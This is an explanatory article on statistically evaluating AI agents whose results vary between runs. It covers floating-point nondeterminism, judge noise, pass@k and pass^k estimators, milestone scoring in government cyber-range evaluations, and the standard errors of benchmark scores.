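# Evaluating autonomous AI agents whose results vary across repeated runs

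## What a run is, and why identical runs end differently

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer, reading and editing files, searching the web or sending requests to other software. Researchers evaluate agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose outcomes they can check. A coding agent might have to fix a bug in a real software project, and a hacking agent might have to break into a practice computer. Researchers usually report the percentage of tasks the agent completed.

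An agent that completes a task once may fail it the next time, even with the same instructions and settings. A score from one attempt per task therefore depends partly on the agent and partly on luck. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) observe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers run an agent once per task and report the fraction of tasks that succeeded. Repeating the attempts reduces the role of luck but takes more money and machine time. The evaluator must also decide what counts as success over several attempts, and how large a difference between two agents must be to be credible.

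### The parts of an evaluation

The language model inside an agent is its *backbone model*. The program around it is the *scaffold*, also called a harness, framework or orchestrator. The scaffold supplies the instructions and tools and keeps a memory of what has happened. It also runs a loop in which the model writes an action, the computer carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text.

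A benchmark tests a model together with its scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can greatly affect the results. Bjarnason and colleagues put Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model from Mistral, into two scaffolds and gave both agents the same coding tasks. The agent solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other.

A *run* is one complete attempt by one agent at one task, with nothing from earlier attempts left in the agent's memory or the environment. A *benchmark pass* is one run of every task. The *trajectory* is the full record of a run: the model's text, its tool calls, and whatever the environment returned. The *scorer* is the procedure that marks a finished run as a pass or a fail. It may be a set of automated tests, a comparison with a known answer, or an LLM judge, which is a second language model that reads the trajectory and gives a verdict.

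Hacking tasks have a particularly simple scorer. In *penetration testing*, a security specialist tries to break into a system with its owner's permission, to find the weaknesses before a criminal does. *Capture-the-flag* exercises turn this work into a puzzle. The organiser plants a secret string, the *flag*, where a player can reach it only by overcoming the system's defences, for instance in a file that only an administrator can open. The player proves success by submitting the flag, and the scorer only checks whether the string matches, so there is little to dispute. However, a run that stops one step short of the flag gets the same zero as a run that got nowhere.

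Suppose an agent attempts the same practice machine ten times and captures the flag in three of the attempts. The *task success probability* is the chance that this agent, under these settings, succeeds at this task in one run, and these ten attempts give an estimate of 0.3. The estimate is rough, because an agent with a true probability of 0.5 would still succeed three times or fewer in about 17% of such series. If 0.3 is right, an evaluator who runs the agent once has a 70% chance of recording a failure, and two evaluators who each run it once have a 42% chance of getting different results, even if neither makes a mistake.

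The most common headline score, pass@1, is the average of this probability over all tasks in a benchmark. Two other measures are based on the same probability. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

### Sampling and rounding

The most familiar cause of variation is deliberate random sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature gives unlikely tokens a greater chance of being drawn. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which engineers call greedy decoding. The model computes each new set of probabilities from the text so far, so one different draw can change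 everything after it.

Even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw, runs still differ in practice because computers round numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 essay by Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of adding 1230 and 23.4. The exact sum is 1253.4, but a machine that keeps only three significant digits stores 1250. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. In one of the essay's demonstrations, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

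A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and a graphics processor (GPU) shares this work among many cores. The computations that generate text normally include no step whose result depends on which core finishes first. For example, multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives results that agree to the last bit. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation for why the order of the additions would change between identical requests, which is that parallel threads do their work in a varying order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and disputes it.

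On this account, outputs vary because the batch size varies. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits single sums across several cores and then combines the parts, which changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. Someone who knew every request on the server could predict every output exactly, but a single user sees only their own request and can get a different answer at a busy hour than at a quiet one.

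The experiments of Yuan and colleagues fit this account better than their own wording does. They varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, each of which can change the order of the sums without any race between cores. They ran four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding under all twelve combinations of these settings. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation (the typical distance of a result from the average) of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve combinations. Each problem counts for 3.33 points, so this is a difference of fewer than three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

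An error in a distant decimal place can change an answer only when two candidate words are nearly tied. In one example from the study, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration, but 46.64% and 46.65% under another. Greedy decoding picks the more probable word however small the margin, so the two texts differ from that word on. Reasoning models produce many such near ties, and because their outputs are long, an early difference has plenty of room to grow.

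Engineers can suppress most of this variation. The effect is strongest in BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps only 7 bits for the digits of a number, compared with 23 in FP32. More than 90% of the MATH500 answers diverged at some point between configurations with BF16, compared with 2.2% with FP32. FP32 takes about twice the memory and twice the running time. Special software can also make the outputs identical whatever the batch, but *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that this involves a trade-off too.

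These repairs make a run repeatable, but they do not make it typical of the agent's performance. If an agent has a success probability of 0.3 and the software makes every rounding error identical across runs, repeating the run gives the evaluator the same outcome and no new information about that probability. Yuan and colleagues recommend random sampling with several runs when the budget allows it, and reserve FP32 for evaluators limited to one greedy run.

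### Tools, environments and hosted models

Unlike a chatbot's answer, an agent's run continues after the model stops writing, through tools and other computers that add their own variation. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, list the sources of variation by component. The environment contributes delays, rate limits and unstable responses. The evaluation software contributes retries, waiting periods and timeouts. The wording of a task can also add variation if it is vague enough for the agent to interpret it differently from one run to the next. Mustahsan and colleagues found that most benchmarks don't explicitly measure any of these sources.

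In their own experiments, they allowed 120 seconds per query and counted every timeout or unrecoverable error as a wrong answer, because a real user would also get no answer. This rule is defensible, but it means that a slow search service can lower an agent's score even when the agent hasn't changed. Trials of hacking agents have a similar problem when target machines go down or keep traces of an earlier run.

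Timing can also decide whether the scaffold works. Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, describe a benchmark for coding assistants that they run every night on their own product. In one weekly check, they found that when the agent made several tool calls in parallel, the program could crash depending on which call finished first. The fault was barely visible in the final answers, but they found it because the evaluation kept whole trajectories, including why each session ended.

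Many evaluators pay a provider for access to the backbone model instead of running it themselves. The provider can change the server software, the number format or the model itself without changing the model's name. If that happens between March and June, runs from those two months are not repetitions of the same experiment, and evaluators outside the company often can't tell. A cautious evaluator will at least record the dates and the exact model version, and will alternate runs of the agents being compared instead of testing one this month and the other next month.

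Even at a single point in time, results can depend on how a model is accessed. Podivilov and colleagues tested GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, on their own hardware and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various providers. On their quality index, which runs from 0 to 100, the self-hosted version averaged 67.3 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.9, and the OpenRouter version scored 60.6. This gap of about seven standard deviations doesn't establish that the service delivered a weaker model. The OpenRouter version did better on the automated checks, the index's only objective component, with 80.6% against 72.5%. Its lower overall score came from the parts that an LLM judge graded.

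Another model in the same comparison, Kimi K2.6, came last with 28.1. Of 21 written reviews of its tool use, 20 reported malformed tool arguments, which the evaluators traced to OpenRouter's software. The tools worked when the arguments were correctly formed. Repeated runs measure how much results vary, but no number of them would remove the effect of a fault like this, because it pushes every run in the same direction.

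### The judge that scores the run

Unlike checking a flag, scoring many agent tasks requires interpretation, and evaluators increasingly leave that to a language model. Sampling and rounding affect this judge just as they affect the agent, so it may pass a trajectory once and fail the same trajectory the next time.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ToolSandBox*, tried to separate variation in the agent's runs from variation in the judge's scoring. Their benchmark, built at Apple, has 258 tasks in which an agent must extract information from images and use it in simulated phone applications. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, passes a run only if it meets five criteria. The researchers repeated the whole evaluation three times for two models, generating new trajectories each time, and found standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi K2.6. When they held one set of trajectories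 fixed and ran only the judge three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79.

The judge alone appears nearly as noisy as the agent and judge together. This comparison assumes that both sets of figures come from the same experiment, but the repeated evaluations of GPT-5.4 are labelled "thinking-high" and the repeated judgements "code-exec". The two configurations are very probably the same. The published table omits the first of the three judge scores for GPT-5.4, but the other two and the mean imply that it was 41.5%, which is exactly the main result for the thinking-high setting.

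The larger difficulty is that there were only three runs. Every new trajectory also gets a new verdict, so the first pair of figures already includes the judge's noise and ought to exceed the second pair. For Kimi K2.6 the first figure is smaller, which would make no sense if both were exact. But estimates from three runs are very imprecise. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.21 from three runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 7.6. The experiment supports the claim that judge noise is not negligible compared with the agent's variation, but not a percentage split between the two.

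Changing the judge affects scores much more than having the same judge score the trajectories again. When Ma and colleagues had two other models score the same trajectories, the success rate of the best agent, based on Claude 4.5 Opus, rose from 48.8% with the default judge to 53.5% with one and 58.5% with the other. The ranking of the agents hardly changed. The default judge was also stricter than human experts. In a sample of 100 trajectories, it passed 34, while the majority of three experts passed 44. A comparison between two agents under one judge may well hold despite these differences, but a comparison between scores from papers that used different judges may not.

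### Ten passes for every agent

The evidence for these causes comes mostly from separate experiments, and the mathematics tests among them did not involve agents. Bjarnason and colleagues provide the largest measurement of how much whole benchmark scores change when the same agent runs again. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks in which an agent must resolve a reported problem in a real software project and automated tests check the repair. They combined three backbone models with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. Each of the six agents made ten passes through the benchmark at the temperature the model's developers suggest and ten at temperature 0, for a total of 120 passes and 60,000 trajectories.

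Scores in percent, mean of ten passes ± standard deviation, from Bjarnason and colleagues:

| Backbone model | Scaffold | Suggested temperature | Score at suggested temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
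| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents) scored between 28.8% and 32.4% with nano-agent at its suggested temperature. A paper could have reported any of those ten results as the agent's score. The median standard deviation across the twelve conditions was 1.5 points. With that much variation, two passes of the same agent will differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. Papers regularly report improvements of 2 or 3 points.

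Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation in scores. The standard deviations at temperature 0 range from 1.0 to 1.8 points, and they are no lower than at the suggested temperature in any row of the table. Bjarnason and colleagues call this counter-intuitive. It may be partly chance, since a standard deviation from ten passes is uncertain by about a quarter of its value. Temperature 0 clearly does not make scores stable, but there is too little evidence to conclude that it makes them noisier.

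Setting the temperature to 0 can also change what the evaluator set out to measure. DeepSWE-preview scored 11 points lower at temperature 0 with one scaffold and 15 points lower with the other, while Devstral-2's score did not change. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 for reproducibility would have reported a much weaker DeepSWE agent than the one its developers recommend, and the results would still have varied just as much between runs.

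The experiment covers only one kind of task, and both scaffolds keep the entire conversation in the model's context. Many products shorten or summarise long conversations, which may well add more variation. The researchers ran two of the models on their own machines and reached Devstral-2 through Mistral's service. Results varied in both setups, so a fault in one installation is an unlikely explanation.

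### Where two trajectories part

Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs of the same task token by token and recorded the first position where two of them differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B with the same scaffold, it was token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delayed the first difference by a sentence or two, but in either case it came within the first 1% of the trajectory.

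These positions also help show whether the variation at temperature 0 comes from the model's arithmetic or from the environment, which the scores leave open. After 32 or 56 tokens, an agent has usually written only the start of its first train of thought. Hardly any tool has returned a result, so slow or unstable tools can hardly cause the typical first difference, though rounding in the model's arithmetic can. Tools may still push the runs further apart later.

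Two runs of the same task can diverge at a single token and end differently. In one example, the agent, Qwen3-32B with nano-agent at temperature 0, had to make a small addition to the class that divides long lists into pages in Django, a Python framework for building websites. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory and so saw more of the surrounding code. Both found the right file, but the first run failed because it inserted the new code in the wrong place, which caused a syntax error. The second inserted the code in the right place and passed.

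The example doesn't quite prove that one phrase decided the outcome. After token 94 the two runs passed through many more near ties, any of which could have mattered as much. To show that the phrase was responsible, we would have to restart the agent many times from each of the two versions and compare the success rates. The pair does show that opposite results can follow from a difference no reader would have thought worth noting. Most early differences are presumably harmless, since two runs typically diverge within a few dozen tokens and yet an agent's ten scores lie within a few points of each other.

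### Which tasks are unstable

A total score can stay fairly stable across runs while individual tasks switch between success and failure, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Podivilov and colleagues examined task-level results from five runs of their agent, using the self-hosted GLM-5.1, on 16 scenarios. Each scenario was run with two simulated users, one neutral and one mildly hostile, making 32 points in all. They deliberately chose a mid-range model that was strong enough to finish many scenarios but inconsistent enough to reveal variation.

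The agent passed the automated checks in all five runs on 15 of the points and failed in all five on one. Results were mixed on the other 16: three points had one success, five had two, four had three, and four had four. The researchers describe the variation as concentrated in a small set of unstable points, but those points make up half the benchmark. Some of the other half may also be unstable, since an agent with a 0.9 probability of success on a point would pass all five runs 59% of the time.

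The researchers report a standard deviation of only 0.94 for the quality index and take this as evidence that their compact benchmark is stable. But the index averages six components, only one of which is the pass rate on the automated checks. If the 32 points vary independently, their individual records imply that this pass rate has a standard deviation of about six percentage points between runs. Averaging it with five steadier scores from the judge reduces the standard deviation to about one point. In the researchers' own breakdown, the automated checks account for 60.5% of the index's variance, far more than any component the judge scores.

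Six points is several times the scatter that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the difference comes from the number of tasks. Lucky and unlucky runs largely cancel out over 500 tasks, but much less so over 32. Penetration-testing benchmarks have few, expensive tasks, usually closer to 32 than to 500.

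## Measuring success over repeated runs

After running every task several times, an evaluator must combine the results, such as three successes in ten runs of one task, into a score. The simplest score is pass@1, the fraction of each task's runs that succeed, averaged over all tasks. If every task has the same number of runs, pass@1 equals the average score across full runs of the benchmark.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, averaged over all tasks. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, averaged in the same way. If a task has success probability p and the runs are independent, all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. All k succeed with probability pᵏ. With p = 0.3 and five runs, at least one run succeeds 83.2% of the time and all five succeed 0.24% of the time. When k is 1, both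 measures equal the average success probability, pass@1.

Pass@k comes from research on models that write programs. Kulal and colleagues used it in 2019, generating k programs for each problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them passed its tests. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) pointed out that results from this procedure can vary widely, and introduced the estimator explained below. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, with a matching estimator, for customer-service agents.

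### Estimating the measures from a limited number of runs

Suppose an agent captured the flag in 3 of 10 runs and the evaluator wants pass@5. The estimator of Chen and colleagues calculates the fraction of all possible groups of five runs that contain at least one success. If the evaluator instead split the ten runs into two groups of five and checked each for a success, the answer would depend on the split. There are 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, and 21 of these groups consist entirely of failures. The other 231 contain at least one success, so the estimate is 231/252, or 0.917.

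For c successes in m runs, with C(a, b) as the number of ways to choose b items from a, the two estimators for one task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

The second formula counts the groups made up entirely of successes. With 3 successes in 10 runs, only one of the 120 possible groups of three qualifies, so pass^3 is 0.008. No group of five can qualify, so the estimate of pass^5 is 0.

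Both estimators are unbiased, which means their average over many repetitions of the whole experiment equals the true value. Any five runs chosen in advance are independent, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)⁵. Each of the 252 groups therefore gives the right answer on average, and so does their mean. The groups share runs, which affects how much the estimate varies but not its average.

A more obvious method is to put the observed success rate straight into the formula, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.832, instead of 0.917. This is equivalent to drawing five runs from the ten and putting each one back before drawing the next. The same failure can appear several times in a group, which makes groups without a success more common. But Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that drawing an old run again is not the same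 as making a new attempt. For pass^k, the method overestimates instead, because it can also draw the same success repeatedly. For pass^3 it gives 0.027, more than three times the unbiased estimate.

If the agent's true probability of success is 0.3, the correct pass@5 is 0.832, and the shortcut matches it because exactly three of the ten runs succeeded. But the evaluator doesn't know the true probability, and another ten runs of the same agent might produce one success or five. Over all such series, the shortcut averages 0.760, while the unbiased estimator averages 0.832. A single estimate from the unbiased estimator can still be inaccurate, since it is too high after three successes and too low after one (0.5) or none (0).

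When an agent fails every run, the estimator gives a pass@k of 0 for every k, even though the agent's true success probability may be above zero. For example, an agent with a success probability of 0.1 fails ten times in a row 35% of the time, and its true pass@5 is 0.41.

### Two agents with the same average

Two hypothetical agents both have a pass@1 of 0.5. One succeeds half the time on every task, while the other always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

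| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Always succeeds on half of the tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Retries help the first agent a great deal but don't help the second at all. The evaluator must calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task before averaging, because putting the overall pass@1 of 0.5 into the formulas would give 0.875 and 0.125 for both agents.

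Real agents fall between these extremes. In τ-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer of a shop or an airline by changing a database while following the company's rules. A run succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the required information. On the 115 retail tasks, GPT-4o had a pass@1 of about 61% and a pass^8 of about 25%. If its success probability had been 0.61 on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so its success probability must have been close to 1 on many of the tasks.

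Bjarnason and colleagues made ten passes through SWE-bench Verified, which allow the same comparison for coding agents. DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, it therefore solves 15.5% of the tasks every time, 37.4% in some runs but not others, and 47.1% never. If the agent had a 34.4% chance of solving each task, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. If it had always solved the same 34.4% of tasks and never the rest, both would have been 34.4%. The measured figures lie roughly midway between these two cases. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, which leaves 27.1% of tasks with mixed results.

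Two agents in the experiment had nearly equal averages, much like the invented pair. Devstral-2 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0 had a pass@1 of 35.4%, one point above DeepSWE-preview with the same scaffold. The gap was wider on pass@5, where Devstral-2 reached 60.3% and DeepSWE-preview 52.9%. Someone who planned to make five attempts at each task would therefore have good reason to prefer Devstral-2.

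Bjarnason and colleagues call pass@k an optimistic bound and pass^k a pessimistic one. These names are a little misleading, because the figures apply only to the chosen k. Increasing k from five to ten can raise an agent's pass@k and lower its pass^k.

### Choosing a measure

Yao and colleagues associate pass@k with discovery and pass^k with reliability. Breaking into a computer is a discovery task because the attacker needs only one success, and they can usually recognise it by checking whether they can open the protected files. If failed attempts have little downside, the attacker can keep trying, so a model with a pass@1 of 10% could still be dangerous. An evaluator assessing whether a model would help such an attacker should therefore look at pass@k.

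When an agent rebooks flights for a company's customers, a correct booking on the third attempt doesn't help a customer whose first booking was wrong. If each customer makes one request, pass@1 already gives the expected share of customers who are served correctly. Pass^k measures how likely the agent is to handle the same request correctly in all k attempts. That matters most when a single failure does serious damage, or when a process repeats the same task and needs every repetition to work.

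An agent can appear to improve on one measure but not on another. Milletarì and Kundu tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 500 tasks from five areas of business, before and after additional reinforcement learning. Pass@1 rose in all five areas, for example from 47.9% to 62.4% in banking support. The difference in pass@5 was too small to distinguish from chance, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. Estimates of pass^k, however, were higher after training. They interpret these results to mean that training made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones. This would be a real improvement for a company, but would make little difference to an attacker with twenty attempts per target.

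### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k never falls as k increases, and it approaches 1 for any task with a success probability above zero. An agent that succeeds in 1% of runs has a pass@100 of 63%. Chen and colleagues' programming model, Codex, solved 28.8% of their 164 problems with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. A pass@k score therefore means little unless the reader knows k, and two scores are comparable only at the same k.

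Some penetration-testing studies run an agent five times on each target, count the target as solved if any run succeeds, and report the resulting pass@5 figure simply as a success rate. An agent with a 0.3 probability of success on every target would score 83% on average, and would appear to beat an agent that solved 60% of targets with one run each. Short summaries can also omit the number of attempts. In its list of publications, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes GPT-5.5 as the second model to solve one of its simulated network attacks from end to end. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts.

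Pass@k also assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe the measure as the result of letting an oracle, which already knows the tests, pick the best of k outputs. When they generated a hundred programs per problem with Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training, at least one program was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the choice was correct for only 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% when the model generated a single program. This difficulty doesn't arise in capture-the-flag exercises, where the player can check a flag at once, but a coding agent's user often has no complete set of tests.

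The score also leaves out the cost of the attempts. Suppose one agent succeeds 60% of the time and costs five times as much per run as another that succeeds 30% of the time. An attacker could buy five runs of the second agent for the price of one run of the first, and have an 83% chance of at least one success. The same money could pay for one longer run instead. AISI has found that raising the limit on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability, so even pass@1 depends on how long the evaluator lets each run continue.

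In a real attack, failures can alert the defenders. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 and that half of the failures lead the defenders to shut the attacker out. The chance of success within five attempts is then 46%, compared with 83% if the attacker is never shut out. Benchmarks usually start every run with a fresh copy of the target, while a real target may change after the first attempt. Pass@k is therefore most relevant to an attacker who can practise on a private copy or move between many similar targets.

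Ten runs can't provide a reliable estimate of pass@100. The unbiased estimator needs at least k runs, because it forms groups of k from them. The shortcut formula can be computed for any k, but it depends heavily on small probabilities that ten runs can't measure. If an agent has a 3% chance of success on a task, it fails all ten runs 74% of the time, and the formula then gives a pass@100 of 0%. The true value is 95%. Milletarì and Kundu refer readers to Pahan Dewasurendra's *Extrapolation is an assumption* on this problem.

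### Partial credit for unfinished attacks

All three measures count each run as either a success or a failure. On a very hard task, every agent may fail every run, so the measures can't show which agent came closest to succeeding. To compare partial progress, the evaluator can divide the task into steps, called milestones, and record how many each run completes.

AISI uses this method for The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts without any passwords and must reach a protected database. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, gives results for runs of up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts and finished the whole attack in three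 of them, the first model to do so. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps. Without milestones, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, like much weaker models.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, one more than in the earlier results that The Decoder reported. In its May post, AISI did not explain the difference.

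The two Mythos Preview results come from different checkpoints, so they are not repeated measurements of one agent. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the early checkpoint as close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and the later one as much stronger. The increase from 3 to 6 completions is consistent with that description, though with ten attempts each, luck could account for much of it. The choice of k also affects how large the change looks. The completion rate doubled, but estimated pass@5 rose only from 0.917 to 1, because only four runs in the second series failed and any five must therefore include a success.

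An average number of steps can be hard to interpret. If one agent always stops after step 16 and another completes all 32 steps in half its runs and none in the rest, both average 16, but only the second ever reaches the database. The April figures for Mythos Preview show a milder version of this problem. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total, and the three finished runs account for 96 of those. The other seven therefore averaged about 18, not far above the average for Opus 4.6. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Mythos Preview because it excludes that model's best runs and keeps all of Opus 4.6's, but it suggests that much of the six-step lead came from a few complete runs.

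The average also gives every step the same weight, although some may take a minute and others may stop most agents, so a gain from 4 steps to 8 may mean much more or much less than a gain from 28 to 32. Chen and colleagues faced a related choice with programming problems. Earlier researchers had reported the share of tests each program passed, because so few programs were fully correct that the main score was unstable. Chen and colleagues decided against this measure. A program that passes nine tests out of ten is still wrong, just as an attacker who completes 31 steps still hasn't reached the database.

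The order of the steps also matters, because an agent that gets stuck early never attempts the later ones. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

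AISI's charts show the lowest, highest and average number of steps completed, which gives some idea of the spread. But the range tends to widen with more runs, and AISI ran some models five times at the full budget and others ten. With so few runs, an evaluator could list the number of steps completed in each one, so that readers could distinguish an agent that always stops at the same obstacle from one that occasionally gets past it.

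## Calculating the uncertainty of a score

A benchmark score of 34% can estimate how well an agent does on the tasks in the benchmark, or how well it would do on other tasks of the same kind. A company that tests whether an agent can break into the company's thirty servers needs the first estimate. A laboratory that tests a model on thirty practice machines to judge how much it would help a criminal needs the second, because a criminal would attack other machines.

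The same score has a different uncertainty in each case. The company's only source of error is chance variation between runs, and it can make that error as small as it likes with enough runs. The laboratory also has to allow for its choice of machines, because another thirty might have been easier or harder. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, accounts for this by treating the tasks as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population. Milletarì and Kundu use the same model but stress that it is an assumption. Benchmark designers often choose tasks deliberately, and extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative choice.

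### Variance within tasks and between tasks

The *standard error* of a score is the standard deviation the score would have if the evaluator repeated the whole experiment many times. It is easiest to calculate from the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, because the variances of independent errors add up.

Suppose a benchmark has n tasks and the agent runs each one m times. Each run scores 1 or 0, so if the agent solves a task with probability p, the variance of a single run's score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves nine times in ten, and zero for one it always or never solves. The *within-task variance*, W, is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. Averaging over m runs divides W by m, and averaging over n tasks divides it by n, so random variation between runs gives the score a variance of W/(mn), which is its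 total variance for the company's question.

For the laboratory's question, p also varies from task to task, and the variance of p is the *between-task variance*, B. Even if the evaluator knew every p exactly, the average over n randomly drawn tasks would have a variance of B/n. The law of total variance allows us to add the two parts:

variance of the score, for new tasks = (B + W/m) / n

Running each task more times reduces only the error from variance between runs of the same task (W), while adding tasks also reduces the error from variance between tasks (B). An evaluator who runs each of twenty tasks a million times still has an error variance of about B/20.

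In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce the variance by more than two thirds, or the standard error by more than 42%. Miller advises repeating runs until W/m is small compared with B, after which further runs reduce the variance very little.

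Miller also uses this split to argue against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. In a true-or-false test with the same even spread, temperature 0 turns every probability above one half into 1 and every probability below it into 0. W falls to 0, but B triples to 1/4. The variance with one run per task is unchanged, and repeating the runs no longer reduces it. The example is idealised, since real agents still vary at temperature 0, but it shows that a setting that makes runs more repeatable can make the score a less reliable estimate of performance on new tasks.

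To get the standard error for new tasks, the evaluator calculates the agent's success rate on each of the n tasks, takes the standard deviation of those rates, and divides it by √n. B and W don't need to be estimated separately, because the rates vary both between tasks and because each comes from only m runs, so their variance already estimates B + W/m. For the benchmark's own tasks, the evaluator instead calculates r(1 − r)/(m − 1) for each task, where r is its observed success rate, adds up the results, takes the square root and divides by n. This requires at least two runs per task. Both calculations also work for pass@k. For new tasks, the evaluator replaces the success rates with per-task pass@k estimates, and for the benchmark's own tasks, the evaluator uses Milletarì and Kundu's exact variance formula.

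### What ten runs achieve

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a score of 34.4% ± 1.5 points for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym on 500 tasks, which is enough to estimate both variances. One pass contains one run of each task, so the variance of its score is W/500. Squaring 0.015 and multiplying by 500 gives a W of about 0.11.

A single run of a randomly chosen task succeeds with probability 0.344, so its variance is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.226. This variance is the sum of B and W. Since W is about 0.11, B is also about 0.11. For this agent, random variation between runs of the same task and differences between tasks contribute about equally to the variance of a single result.

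| Runs per task | Standard error for these 500 tasks (points) | Standard error for new tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

Going from one run per task to ten takes 4,500 extra runs. It reduces the standard error for these tasks by two thirds, but the standard error for new tasks by only a quarter.

These estimates use rounded figures and only ten passes. The agent's pass@5 of 52.9% and pass^5 of 15.5% provide a rough check. If the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, those two figures suggest that about 60% of the variance lies between tasks. The standard error for new tasks after ten runs would then be 1.7 points instead of 1.6.

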